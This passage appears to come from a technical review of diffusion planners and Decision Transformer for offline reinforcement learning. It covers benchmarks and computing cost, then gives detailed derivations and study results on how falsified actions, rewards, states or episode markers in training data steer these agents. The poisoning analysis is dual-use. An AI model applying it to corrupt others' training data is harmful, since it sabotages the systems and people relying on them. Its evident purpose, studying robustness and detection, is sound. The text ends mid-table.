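| Hopper dataset | Diffuser | States and actions | Current action only | States only (Decision Diffuser) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
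| medium | 58.5 | 66.3 | 54.1 | 79.3 |
| medium-replay | 96.8 | 76.5 | 66.5 | 100.0 |
| medium-expert | 107.6 | 111.3 | 105.6 | 111.8 |

On Hopper, replacing the return predictor with a return label raised the score on two datasets but lowered it by 20 points on the replay data. Then leaving out the actions as well raised the score on all three, though the difference on the medium-expert data is negligible. The return label alone therefore does not explain Decision Diffuser's results there.

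A second experiment tested whether jumpy torques are the reason. A simulated gripper had to push a cube to a target, controlled either by torques or by changes of position, which form a much smoother sequence. With position control, generating the actions made almost no difference (87.3% success, against 87.8% for the state-only plan). With torque control, it lowered success from 84.7% to 71.8%, which fits the explanation well.

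### Combining constraints and skills

The label doesn't have to be a return. It can also mark a constraint that a trajectory satisfies or a skill that it demonstrates, and the program can combine several labels $y_i$ by adding up their effects:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + \omega \sum_i \left(\epsilon_{y_i} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}}\right)$$

In the simplest test, half of the training trajectories ended inside a circle of radius 1, and the other half ended outside a circle of radius 0.7. Ajay and colleagues then conditioned the model on both constraints at once, and 91.3% of the generated trajectories ended in the ring between the circles.

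Decision Diffuser was also trained on 10,000 demonstrations of a robot arm stacking four blocks. Each demonstration was labelled with one constraint, such as "block 1 is above block 2". The table shows how often the model's plans succeeded.

| Task | Diffuser, one constraint | Decision Diffuser, one constraint | Decision Diffuser, several constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 45.6% | 58.0% | 60.3% |
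| Rearranging | 58.9% | 62.7% | 67.2% |

Combining constraints did not lower the success rate, although the training data contained no demonstrations of the combinations. CQL never succeeded, even with one constraint. A conventional controller moved the arm along the planned states, so the experiment tested the planner but not the inverse dynamics model.

The skill experiments used a four-legged robot with three gaits and 2,500 demonstrations of each. When bounding and pacing were requested together, the robot alternated between them within one run. A separate classifier labelled 60.1% of the timesteps as bounding and 38.5% as pacing. (The paper's text swaps the two figures.) Giving the network the sum of the two labels produced no gait, because that input never occurred in training.

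The formula assumes that the labels are independent once the trajectory is known. Ajay and colleagues found that it still worked when this assumption was violated, as long as some trajectory could satisfy all the labels. Contradictory labels led to incoherent behaviour. A related formula excludes a behaviour by subtracting the effect of its label, but the method cannot combine labels with "or".

### Distribution shift at run time

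Ajay and colleagues' claim that Decision Diffuser faces no risk of distribution shift is fair for training, but the model can receive unfamiliar inputs at run time in several ways.

If few recorded episodes come close to the maximum return, requesting a return of 1 with a guidance scale above 1 pushes the model towards plans that the data barely covers. Lu and colleagues found that a fixed request of 1 can lead to unrealistic or unstable plans, so they had to search for the best value between 0.5 and 1.5 for each task.

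The inverse dynamics model is also exposed to errors in the plan. If the plan has Hopper rise by half a metre in one timestep, no torque can achieve that, but the model still outputs a torque. In an appendix on combining labels, Ajay and colleagues acknowledge that the planned pairs of states must come from the same distribution as the training data, or the predicted actions can be wrong.

Finally, the robot may end up somewhere other than planned. Replanning at every timestep corrects small deviations, but it can't help much once the robot is in a posture missing from the data, because the program then inserts that posture into the grid as the fixed start of the next plan.

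Randomness is another problem. Ajay and colleagues repeated the cube-pushing task, replacing the chosen action with a random one at different rates, and trained on new data for each rate.

| Share of random actions | Decision Diffuser | Diffuser | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.7 | 72.4 | 73.2 | 55.2 |
| 5% | 77.3 | 63.2 | 61.8 | 49.3 |
| 10% | 53.2 | 52.3 | 51.2 | 25.8 |
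| 15% | 41.3 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 15.1 |

Decision Diffuser's lead of more than 11 points over CQL disappeared at 10%. An and Zhou attribute this to luck in the return labels, the weakness it shares with Decision Transformer, rather than to distribution shift. They add that a generated plan shows only one possible future, and its return doesn't give the average result of taking its first action. If the plan's good outcome depended on luck, the actions chosen by the inverse dynamics model cannot reproduce that luck.

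The method also assumes that the state contains everything relevant. This assumption fails for a robot running in a changing wind if the state doesn't include the wind. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, four consecutive observations are enough to identify such a hidden factor, and their planner estimates it while generating the plan.

### Design choices that have held up

Lu and colleagues trained more than 6,000 diffusion models on D4RL to find out which parts of a planner matter. They first searched for the best combination, which they named Diffusion Veteran, then changed its parts one at a time.

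Planning states and inferring the actions with an inverse dynamics model did clearly better than generating states and actions together in the kitchen and ant-maze tasks, and about as well in the simpler point mazes. The paper suggests that actions become harder to generate as their number of dimensions grows. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two methods' average scores were close (69.5 and 67.9) on Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated hand with about 30 controllable joints.

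Classifier-free guidance did less well. Diffusion Veteran uses a simpler method. It generates 50 plans without guidance, scores each with a network trained to predict the return, and keeps the best. The table compares the options within the same planner. The first three columns give each method's best average over the planning strides tested, where a stride is the number of timesteps between planned states.

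| Method | Kitchen | Ant mazes | Point mazes | Adroit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate 50 plans, keep the best | 83.8 | 83.2 | 163.6 | 69.5 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 88.6 | 57.1 | 93.5 | 67.7 |
| Classifier guidance | 62.3 | 71.3 | 127.3 | 62.0 |
| No guidance | 64.5 | 68.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |

Classifier-free guidance was worse than no guidance in the ant mazes, but it was best in the kitchen, where most of the recorded behaviour is mediocre. Lu and colleagues suspect that choosing among unguided plans works when the data already contains many near-optimal trajectories. This makes sense, because the program can only choose from the plans the model generates.

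A longer stride also helped, but not always. Planning states 25 timesteps apart instead of one raised the ant-maze average from 57.8 to 83.2, but a stride of 5 lowered it to 29.6. The stride therefore has to be tuned, despite the paper's general recommendation.

The U-Net has performed worst. A transformer beat it on eight of nine tasks in the main study. On Adroit, a transformer with 2.6 million parameters averaged 69.5, while a U-Net with 4 million scored about the same as random actions. The U-Net needed 63 million parameters to reach 67.8. Transformers with one layer also failed on most tasks, and those with three layers did no better than those with two.

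Decision Diffuser can still perform well when tuned well. Lu and colleagues tried 35 combinations of requested return and guidance scale for each Adroit task, and Decision Diffuser's best results averaged 71.2, slightly above their own planner's.

Decision Diffuser's record on stitching is much less convincing. Ajay and colleagues trained it on 500 trajectories from A to B and 500 from B to C in an open area, and they show pictures of generated paths from A to C but give no success rate. They suggest that guidance with low-temperature sampling implicitly performs dynamic programming. In published results on the ant mazes, where stitching matters, Decision Diffuser averages 3.0 and Diffuser 13.3. Diffusion Veteran scores 83.2, so diffusion planners can solve these mazes. It uses a different network and stride, and it learns from modified rewards, with a penalty of 1 for every timestep, so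 that shorter routes have higher returns.

Lo reports a possible explanation from Clark and Shkurti for Diffuser's failure. To combine pieces of different trajectories, a network should make each part of the plan depend mainly on its neighbours and treat all positions in the plan alike. The standard Diffuser network does neither, so it may memorise whole trajectories instead.

The inverse dynamics model has a subtler weakness. An and Zhou note that several actions may lead to similar next states, in which case a network trained with squared error, like Decision Diffuser's, tends towards their average. A diffusion model in its place would avoid that, but it would still choose among the actions according to how often they occur in the data:

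$$p(a \mid s, s') \propto P(s' \mid s, a)\,\beta(a \mid s)$$

Here $s'$ is the planned next state and $\beta$ is the behaviour policy. If two actions reach $s'$ equally well and $\beta$ chose one 90% of the time, the planner will also choose it 90% of the time, even if the other gives a higher reward.

Their remedy is to replace $\beta$ with a policy trained on learned values. This raised the ant-maze average of their base planner from 81.2 to as much as 85.7 and the point-maze average from 159.5 to as much as 168.9. On the nine robot datasets, the gain was only about one point. The averaging problem may be rare on these benchmarks, since Lu and colleagues found that an ordinary inverse dynamics network did about as well as a diffusion one.

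Planning may not be worthwhile for running and hopping. Diffusion Q-learning uses a diffusion model to generate only the current action and trains it with learned values. It averages 87.9 on the nine robot datasets, against 83.5 for Diffusion Veteran and 81.8 for Decision Diffuser. Diffusion Veteran's plans for these robots are also only four states long. Planners do better in the kitchen and the mazes, where the reward depends on reaching particular goals.

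### Computing cost

Decision Diffuser runs its network for 100 denoising steps before every action. Ajay and colleagues measured an average of 1.26 seconds per action on Hopper, or 21 minutes for an episode of 1,000 actions. They reduced this time by reusing the previous plan, adding some noise to it and then removing that noise. With 40 denoising steps, an action took 0.48 seconds and performance did not drop. With 5 steps, it took 0.06 seconds and performance dropped by less than 20%.

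Newer hardware makes diffusion planning faster, but it is still slower than simpler methods. *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (2025) reports 0.287 seconds per action for a planner with 100 steps on a fast consumer graphics card. Doubling the number of steps doubled the time and lowered the Hopper score from 92.1 to 89.9. Using the same extra time to run a second model, which corrects the plan to fit the robot's dynamics, raised the score to 98.2.

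Lo compared Diffuser with implicit Q-learning and with a planner that uses small networks to predict a few intermediate goals. Diffuser needed 8 hours of training and 1.8 seconds per decision. The other two methods trained in 8 and 3 minutes and took less than a millisecond per decision. They scored between 73 and 80 in the medium-sized ant mazes, while Diffuser scored about 28. Diffuser did much better on Hopper, where it beat implicit Q-learning on both datasets, but Lo's implicit Q-learning scores there were well below the published ones.

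Researchers have also trained a new network to imitate the result of many denoising steps in a single step. According to *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this makes Diffuser fast but considerably lowers its return. Another option is to use the diffusion model as a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond, and combine it with TD3-BC. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this combination performs about as well as Decision Diffuser and runs 4.6 times faster.

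## How each part of the training data reaches the model's actions

The 2021 paper that introduced Decision Transformer warned that future training data might come from questionable sources, and that rewards designed by "nefarious actors" could lead to unintended behaviour because the model acts on a requested return. The paper did not test this.

We can derive from the training losses where altered data can enter and how far it can spread. These derivations assume networks that fit their data very well, and only experiments can show how closely real networks follow them.

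| Altered entry | Decision Transformer | Decision Diffuser's planner | Decision Diffuser's inverse dynamics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Target at its own step, input to up to 19 later predictions | Not used | Target |
| Reward | Changes the return-to-go at its own step and all earlier ones | Changes the return label | Not used |
| State | Input to up to 20 predictions | Part of what the planner learns to generate | Input, in two neighbouring pairs of states |

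The figures for Decision Transformer assume a context length of 20.

### False actions, diluted and concentrated

Because training with squared error favours averages, Decision Transformer's ideal prediction for a recent context $c$ and a return-to-go $\hat R$ is

$$f^*(c, \hat R) = \mathbb{E}[a \mid c, \hat R]$$

which is the mean recorded action among trajectories that match both.

Suppose 10,000 clean trajectories pass through the same state and all choose the action +1 there, but only 100 of them reach a high return. An attacker adds 50 false trajectories that pass through the same state, choose −1 and have a high return. Plain behaviour cloning averages over all the trajectories and predicts $(10{,}000 - 50)/10{,}050 = 0.99$. A model conditioned on a high return averages over only the 150 high-return trajectories and predicts $(100 - 50)/150 = 0.33$. The false trajectories are 0.5% of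 the dataset but a third of the trajectories averaged for that prediction.

If the false trajectories had a low return instead, the 9,900 clean low-return ones would dilute them, and a request for a high return would still produce +1. The harm therefore depends on how many clean trajectories have the requested return. In the table, the number of false trajectories stays at 50 and the number of clean trajectories with the requested return varies.

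| Clean trajectories with a high return | Prediction when asked for a high return |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.33 |
| 10 | −0.67 |

Datasets with few good episodes should therefore be the most exposed. Users often request more than the best return in the data, where there are no clean trajectories and any false ones would be the only examples. Cloning the best tenth of the episodes falls in between, since it would keep about 950 clean trajectories along with the 50 false ones and predict 0.90.

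The example assumes that the clean and false trajectories share the same or nearly the same state and that their earlier timesteps look alike. Otherwise the network can distinguish them and predict −1 only after the false history. The example also assumes that the network is flexible enough to predict different actions for different returns. A real network's prediction varies smoothly with the return label, so clean trajectories with slightly lower returns would pull it back towards +1. A network that makes little use of the label would still predict about 0.99.

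The training code that Chen and colleagues published picks episodes with probability proportional to their length, then picks a random starting point within the episode, so every recorded timestep is equally likely to begin a training window. The share of altered transitions, rather than of altered trajectories, therefore determines how much of the training uses false data.

If the actions were instead discrete, with a choice between moving right (clean) and left (false), the ideal network would give left a probability of one third. A program that always takes the most probable move would go right, and the poisoning would have no visible effect until the false trajectories outnumbered the clean high-return ones. A program that samples its moves would go left a third of the time. Once it had gone left, its context would match only the false trajectories, so it would keep going left if they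 did. An altered action can cause this further harm because it is both a training target and part of the input for later predictions.

### False rewards

A false reward cannot teach Decision Transformer an action that nobody recorded. It changes which recorded actions the model associates with a given return.

In the three-step episode with rewards 1, 0 and 2, the returns-to-go are 3, 2 and 2. Changing the last reward to 10 raises all three by 8, to 11, 10 and 10. Changing the first reward from 1 to 9 instead also adds 8 to the episode's return, but it raises only the first return-to-go, giving 11, 2 and 2.

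The late change also fits how the program updates its target at run time. Suppose a user requests 11 and the model repeats the recorded actions. The true rewards of 1 and 0 lower the target to 10 and then leave it there, so the target matches the false labels at every decision. The 8-point shortfall appears only after the last action. With the early change, the target after the first step would be 10 where the data has 2, so the model would receive an input unlike its training data.

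Changing one reward can therefore relabel a whole episode. In a hypothetical Hopper dataset, 100 episodes begin with a measured push and return 3,600, while 50 begin with a violent push and end in a fall at 200. Adding 3,400 to the last reward of each fall gives all 150 episodes the same starting label. If the measured push is +1 and the violent one is −1, a model asked for 3,600 predicts 0.33, although every recorded action is genuine and only 50 numbers have changed. Lowering the rewards of good episodes has a similar effect. If 90 of the 100 good episodes also lost their high labels, the prediction would fall to −0.67.

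False rewards can't affect plain behavior cloning, because it doesn't use rewards. They can affect cloning that is limited to the best episodes, because those episodes are chosen by their returns.

A reward of 3,400 among rewards of about 3 would stand out in any plot of the data. Tampering is harder to notice in a task that gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, because changing the final 0 of a failed trajectory to 1 labels it a success with a value that is normal for the task. Return labels have their clearest advantage over temporal-difference learning in such tasks.

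Dai and colleagues describe Decision Transformer and related models as conditioned behaviour cloning. They found that changing rewards barely affected backdoors aimed at a particular action. This is consistent with the derivation, because in such a backdoor the false action is already a training target and the trigger marks when to use it.

### The same false reward in temporal-difference learning

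Suppose that 100 episodes end with the same state and action as the example, 99 with a reward of 2 and one with the false 10. Temporal-difference learning fits a single value to that state and action, and the best fit is the average, 2.08. Bootstrapping then passes this slightly inflated value back to earlier states in all 100 episodes. Decision Transformer instead keeps each episode's own final label, 10 for the altered episode and 2 for the other 99, so a request for 10 selects the altered one.

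Temporal-difference learning thus dilutes a false reward but spreads its remaining effect across episodes, whereas return conditioning leaves it at full strength in one episode. If the altered transition is the only record of its action, the reward is not diluted. The action's value is then 10, and the maximum in the training target can pass that value on to every earlier state that leads there.

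Discounting reduces the damage to earlier states' values. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra 3,400 points raise the value of a state 500 steps earlier by only about 22. Decision Transformer doesn't discount its returns-to-go, so the same points raise that state's return-to-go label by 3,400.

A false high return affects a return-conditioned model in much the same way as a lucky one, because the model doesn't compare an episode's return with the returns that usually follow the same action.

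### When one extreme value rescales the rest

Networks train better on numbers of moderate size, so most programs rescale the data first. If they compute the scale from the dataset, a single false entry can change the rescaled values of all the genuine ones.

The code by Chen and colleagues avoids this problem for returns by dividing them by a fixed 1,000 for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. A false return of 36,000 becomes 36, and a genuine 3,600 is still 3.6. The target returns are also constants (3,600 and 1,800 for Hopper), so a false return far above them would probably do less harm than one of exactly 3,600. But the program also prints the highest return in the dataset, and a user who based the target on that figure would be asking the model to reproduce the false episode.

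The code scales each number in a state by subtracting its mean across the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose a joint velocity has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over a million timesteps. One false value of 1,000 raises the standard deviation to only about 1.4, but a false value of a million raises it to about 1,000. That shrinks all the genuine velocities a thousandfold and leaves the network with almost no information from that sensor. The program applies the same scaling at run time. A simple range check would catch such a crude attack.

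If a program scaled returns for Decision Diffuser by dividing them by the highest return in the data, a false return of 36,000 would reduce a genuine return of 3,600 to 0.1, and only the false episode would match the request for 1. Dividing by a constant chosen in advance would prevent this. The configuration files of *SkillDiffuser*, a later planner by Liang, Mu and colleagues (2024) that also combines a diffusion model with inverse dynamics, set such a constant to 400, with a comment that the value was determined using rewards from the dataset. A constant calculated from the data protects the other labels only if it was calculated before the data was altered.

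d3rlpy, a library for offline reinforcement learning, has an option that scales rewards automatically. It divides every reward by the difference between the highest and lowest returns in the dataset, unless the user enters those two numbers by hand. If genuine returns range from 0 to 3,600, one false return of 36,000 makes every scaled reward ten times smaller. The library's documentation shows this option with CQL, where the squared temporal-difference error would shrink a hundredfold but the pessimism penalty only tenfold, so the penalty would weigh ten times more relative to the error.

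### Altered states, order and episode boundaries

Decision Transformer takes states as inputs but does not learn to predict them, so a false state does its harm as an input. If someone replaces posture A with posture B in the record, the network learns to apply A's torque in B. It loses one good example for A and gains one bad example for B, and the bad example matters only if the robot gets into posture B. The false state also stays in the context for up to 19 later predictions, but the many genuine states around it can help the network compensate.

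Scattered random errors in the states should therefore do less harm than the same number of errors in the actions, which are training targets. The experiments in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* are consistent with this. Deliberate changes could do more harm than random errors, for instance if they were concentrated on postures the robot often takes.

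The storage format also affects how easily tampering can be detected. Temporal-difference methods usually store separate transitions. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), a study of attacks on learned simulators, notes that each intermediate state then appears twice, as the end of one transition and the start of the next. If an attacker changes only one copy, a simple comparison would reveal the mismatch. One version of the study's attack changes both copies. Decision Transformer's trajectory format stores each state only once, so there is no second copy to compare.

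The order of the rewards also affects the labels. Reversing the rewards 1, 0 and 2 leaves the episode's return at 3 but changes the labels from 3, 2 and 2 to 3, 1 and 1.

Episode boundaries are a less obvious target. The Atari version of Chen and colleagues' code finds the end of each episode from a marker in the data and adds up the rewards between markers. If the marker after the three-step example were missing and the next episode had a return of 20, the code would treat the two as one episode. The labels would become 23, 22 and 22, crediting all three actions with points the agent earned in a different game, even though every state, action and reward was genuine.

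### Decision Diffuser's two networks

In Decision Diffuser, a false action cannot change the plan. It affects only the inverse dynamics model, whose ideal prediction is the mean recorded action for a pair of states:

$$f^*(s, s') = \mathbb{E}[a \mid s, s']$$

This formula does not include the return, so a high return label does not directly increase the poisoned trajectories' share of the data that determines the prediction. If all 10,050 trajectories in the first example record the same movement from $s$ to $s'$, the prediction is 0.99, as in plain cloning. The states can still increase that share. If the 100 clean high-return trajectories and the 50 false ones share a movement that occurs nowhere else in the data, only those 150 count, and the prediction is 0.33 again. This seems plausible for skilled behaviour, since an expert's hop passes through postures that a beginner never reaches.

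A false reward, by contrast, changes which state sequences the planner associates with a return of 1 but doesn't affect the inverse dynamics model. If those sequences end in a fall, an accurate inverse dynamics model will output the actions that cause the fall.

The effect of a false reward also depends on the discount factor. Ajay and colleagues define the return as a discounted sum, and *SkillDiffuser*'s configuration sets the factor at 0.99. At that value, 3,400 false points on the last of 1,000 steps add only about 0.15 to the return from the first step, whereas a false reward near the start would count almost in full. A late false reward would therefore have much less effect on Decision Diffuser's returns than on Decision Transformer's labels.

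The planner also generates one kind of plan or the other, instead of averaging them as Decision Transformer does. With 100 clean and 50 false trajectories at the requested return, plain conditioning would generate a false plan about a third of the time. The program draws a new plan at every timestep. If the draws were independent, the chance of ten clean plans in a row would be below 2%. But each plan has to continue the robot's recent history, so later plans should resemble earlier ones, whether clean or false.

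### Guidance and the size of an error

In a supplement to their paper, Liang and colleagues write classifier-free guidance in a form that shows how errors pass through it:

$$\hat\epsilon = (1-\omega)\,\epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,\epsilon_{\text{cond}}$$

If poisoning shifts the conditional prediction by $\delta$ and does not change the unconditional one, the guided prediction shifts by $\omega\delta$. In the earlier example with a guidance scale of 1.5, a conditional prediction of 0.5 gave a guided prediction of 0.65. If false data raises the conditional prediction by 0.2, to 0.7, the guided prediction rises by 0.3, to 0.95.

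Holding the unconditional prediction fixed is a simplification, since one network makes both predictions, but it is reasonable when the poison is rare overall and common among high-return trajectories. If both predictions shifted by the same amount, guidance would pass the error on without enlarging it. The factor $\omega$ applies to a single denoising step. Later steps may correct the error or add to it, so the error in the finished plan need not be $\omega$ times larger.

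Guidance can also change how often the false behaviour appears. Suppose the data contains 10,000 clean trajectories of one kind, of which 1% have a high return, and 50 of another kind, all with a falsified high return. The earlier formula, $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^\omega$, gives the two kinds weights of $10{,}000 \times 0.01^\omega$ and $50 \times 1^\omega$. Real guidance follows this formula only approximately.

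| Guidance scale | Share of plans of the false kind |
|---|---|
| 1 (plain conditioning) | 33% |
| 1.2 | 56% |
| 1.5 | 83% |
| 1.8 | 95% |

The last three rows cover the range of scales that Ajay and colleagues used. The false share increases because guidance favours behaviour that reliably has a high label, and a forger can give the forged behaviour a high label every time. If the clean high-return trajectories looked different from the other clean ones, their behaviour would also reliably have a high label, and the false share would stay at a third.

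Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) derive a direct relation between guidance and policy improvement in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*. The improvement is relative to the signal used for guidance, so if the returns are falsified, stronger guidance would push the policy further towards the forger's goal.

### Contradictions in the data

None of these losses measures whether an agent really earned a return. Chen and colleagues' code calculates the returns-to-go from the recorded rewards whenever it assembles a training batch. The returns-to-go therefore match the rewards even when the rewards are false, so comparing the two would not reveal the false ones.

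The losses don't compare trajectories with each other either. Hopper is deterministic, so the same state and action must lead to the same reward and next state. If two trajectories record the same state and action but rewards of 3 and 3,400, at least one record is wrong. A Q-function has to give both the same value, so some error remains however long it trains. Decision Transformer treats the two trajectories as examples of different returns. It can fit both perfectly, so the contradiction doesn't show up in its training loss. However, exact repeats are rare when a state consists of eleven continuous numbers, and in a random environment both outcomes may be genuine.

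False actions are easier to detect by their squared error, but concentrating them among fewer clean actions makes them harder to detect. When 50 false actions share an input with 10,000 clean ones, the model predicts 0.99, and the squared error is about 4 for each false action and about 0.0001 for each clean one, a ratio of 40,000. When they share the input with only 100 clean actions, the model predicts 0.33, and the errors are 1.78 and 0.44, a ratio of four.

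## Experiments with corrupted data: how much performance is lost

A plain Decision Transformer tolerates noisy training data better than most temporal-difference methods, at least when the dataset is small. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* found this by training Decision Transformer and six other existing methods on deliberately corrupted data. The comparison did not include Graph Decision Transformer or any diffusion planner.

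### The corruption benchmark

The benchmark uses nine small datasets. Three contain 10% of the medium-replay episodes for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, which leaves HalfCheetah with 20 episodes. Three come from the kitchen tasks, and the last three each contain 50 expert demonstrations for the simulated Adroit hand.

In each test, the researchers altered a randomly chosen 30% of the states, the actions or the rewards. In the random version, they shifted every number in an altered state or action up or down by as much as one standard deviation (a corruption scale of 1.0). They replaced altered rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30, because smaller errors had done little harm.

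For the adversarial version, the researchers trained an implicit Q-learning agent on clean data and used it to search, within the same limits, for the state or action with the lowest estimated value. For rewards, they reversed the sign. They trained every method four times with different random seeds.

The table gives average scores over the nine datasets, first for the random version and then for the adversarial one. Robust IQL is a version of implicit Q-learning designed for corrupted data.

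| Altered element | Decision Transformer | Behaviour cloning | Robust IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 46.0 / 48.4 | 27.2 / 31.2 | 25.4 / 32.0 | 2.8 / 2.1 |
| Actions | 38.5 / 22.1 | 26.6 / 6.3 | 28.0 / 19.2 | 4.7 / 2.7 |
| Rewards | 50.9 / 54.7 | 38.9 / 38.9 | 34.7 / 39.2 | 3.8 / 4.3 |
| Average | 45.1 / 41.7 | 31.1 / 25.5 | 29.3 / 30.1 | 3.8 / 3.0 |

CQL's average of 3.8 is weak evidence that corruption ruins its performance. It scored about zero on all three hand tasks whichever element was corrupted, so it probably learned nothing from 50 demonstrations. On HalfCheetah with random rewards, where it did learn, it scored 30.4 and Decision Transformer scored 9.3.

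Sequence modelling alone does not explain Decision Transformer's lead either. DeFog, a variant built to cope with missing observations, averaged 38.1 under random corruption. Giving Robust IQL's policy the same transformer improved its results considerably, especially on the hand tasks, so some of the benefit comes from the network rather than from avoiding value estimates.

### Separating corruption from scarce data

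The paper shows uncorrupted results only in charts. However, behaviour cloning ignores rewards, so its score in the table for altered rewards, 38.9, is also its score on clean data. Random changes to states or actions lower this score by about 30%, and adversarial changes to actions lower it by 84%.

Decision Transformer's clean score is almost certainly at least 54.7, the score it reached with reversed rewards. Relative to that baseline, it lost at least 16% with random corruption of states, 30% with random corruption of actions and 60% with adversarial corruption of actions. Its percentage loss under random action corruption was about the same as cloning's, so it scored higher there mostly because its clean score was higher.

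The researchers also ran the random tests on the complete robot datasets. The table compares those results with the results for 10% of the episodes, both averaged over the three robots.

| Method | Data used | States altered | Actions altered | Rewards altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | All | 42.1 | 52.4 | 52.3 |
| Decision Transformer | 10% | 20.1 | 19.3 | 24.2 |
| Robust IQL | All | 22.7 | 57.8 | 60.4 |
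| Robust IQL | 10% | 9.7 | 12.8 | 18.6 |
| CQL | All | 30.6 | 25.2 | 37.2 |
| CQL | 10% | 4.4 | 8.2 | 11.1 |

Published clean scores on the complete datasets are 62.0 for Decision Transformer and 72.6 for CQL. These scores come from different training runs, so small differences mean little, but the gap under corruption is large. Decision Transformer lost between 10 and 20 points, while CQL lost between 35 and 47. Scarce data did more damage than corruption when rewards were altered, with Decision Transformer losing about 10 points to the corruption and another 28 when 90% of the episodes were removed.

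When trained on the full dataset, Robust IQL beat Decision Transformer on corrupted actions or rewards, and the paper notes that it might have improved further with longer training. Robust IQL builds on implicit Q-learning, which earlier work found to have some inherent robustness to corrupted data, while many other offline methods fail, according to *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025).

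Robust IQL did much worse than Decision Transformer when the training data contained false states. In a temporal-difference method such as Robust IQL, a false state corrupts both an input and the training target for the previous step.

The comparison also depends on the quality of the data. On 2% of the medium datasets, Decision Transformer and Robust IQL scored about the same, at 34.8 and 35.1. On 2% of the expert datasets, Decision Transformer scored 32.3 and Robust IQL 27.6. The ranking of other value-based methods also changes as corruption increases. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaced between 20% and 40% of the actions in two tasks with random ones. In an ant maze, ReBRAC did better at the lower rates, but the paper's own method did better at 40%.

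### Why false actions can do the most harm

Because Decision Transformer learns the average recorded action for each situation, the direction of the errors matters as well as their size. Random errors average out to zero, so with enough examples they hardly change the prediction. If an attacker shifts 30% of the torques in some situation by one standard deviation in the same direction, the average shifts by 0.3 standard deviations, and collecting more data corrupted in the same way doesn't correct it.

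Adversarial changes to the actions cut Decision Transformer's average score to 22.1, compared with 38.5 for random changes. In the kitchen tasks it scored 5.4, slightly below behaviour cloning's 6.2, so the history and return labels gave it no protection there.

Noise in the states, by contrast, obscures the connection between a posture and the right torque, and more data doesn't correct this. This may explain why false states reduced Decision Transformer's performance more than random false actions did on the complete robot datasets, although on the small datasets the false actions reduced it more.

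Adversarial states did no more harm than random ones: Decision Transformer scored 48.4 with adversarial states and 46.0 with random ones. The attack works by lowering a value function's estimates, but Decision Transformer has no value function. An attack designed against Decision Transformer could do more damage, so these scores are not a worst case.

The reward tests were milder still, because scattered errors largely cancel in a sum. Suppose a 1,000-step Hopper run has a true return of 3,600. Replacing 300 of its rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30 lowers its return label to about 2,520, give or take 300. A 200-step run that ended in a fall, with a true return of 600, would get a label of about 420, give or take 134. Good runs still have the higher labels. Reversing 30% of the signs also preserves the order, since it shrinks every return to roughly 40% of its true value. Neither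 test gives high returns to the bad episodes in particular, as a forger would.

### Several elements at once, and missing actions

*ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark by altering the state, action and reward at the same timesteps. On the nine small datasets, Decision Transformer averaged 29.0 when the changes were random, lower than when any one of the three was changed alone. When the changes were adversarial, it averaged 47.5, more than twice its score with adversarial actions alone.

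It is unclear why additional damage would help. The network may have linked the false actions to the false states beside them and still acted correctly in genuine states, although random changes should then have had the same effect and did not. The search for a low value may also have changed the states more than the actions.

Liu and colleagues also set 30% of the actions in the complete robot datasets to zero, as if a logger had failed to record them. The average score fell from 60.2 to 8.3. Liu and colleagues don't name the learning algorithm for this test, though the clean score is close to Decision Transformer's. With random noise on the same share of actions, Decision Transformer scored 52.4. Zeros do more harm because they all shift the average action toward zero, so a network that learns this average would apply about 70% of the correct torque in every posture.

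### Choosing which actions to replace

An attacker can also concentrate on the actions that matter most. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation*, do this without rewards, which many real datasets lack. They train a network on a small set of expert demonstrations to distinguish an expert's actions from others, and use its scores in place of rewards.

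The attack then estimates each action's contribution with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. It averages what a participant adds over every order in which the participants could join. Suppose action A alone is worth 2, action B alone is worth 4, and together they are worth 10. A adds 2 if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 4. B adds 4 if it joins first and 8 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 6. The attack swaps the actions that contribute most for harmful ones from a generative model.

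This study did test Decision Transformer, on Walker2d's medium-expert data, but no diffusion planner.

| Method on Walker2d medium-expert | Clean | Actions chosen at random | Actions chosen by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 107.7 | 53.7 | 27.6 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 109.9 | 62.4 | 25.7 |

The sequence model lost about three quarters of its score and was no more robust than the temporal-difference method. An attack that used the true rewards to choose the actions reduced its score to 29.7, so the attack without rewards was no less effective.

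The result matches what we would expect from the training loss. A Decision Transformer asked for a high return mainly imitates the expert half of this dataset, and the actions with the largest contributions are probably in that half, where false actions are diluted less. However, this is only one dataset. He and colleagues also don't report how many actions they replaced, so the damage can't be compared fairly with the damage from altering 30% at random.

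### Poisoning rewards without knowing the algorithm

In *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) study an attacker who can change only rewards and doesn't know which algorithm the victim will use. Their attack relies on the fact that many offline methods look for the best policy among those the data supports. The attacker trains agents on the dataset to find good policies and a bad one of this kind. It then raises the rewards of actions close to those of the bad policy and lowers the rewards of actions close to those of the good policies.

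The total change to the rewards was no larger than reversing 30% of them at random would require, so the two attacks are comparable.

| Dataset and victim | Clean | 30% reversed at random | Targeted attack | All reversed |
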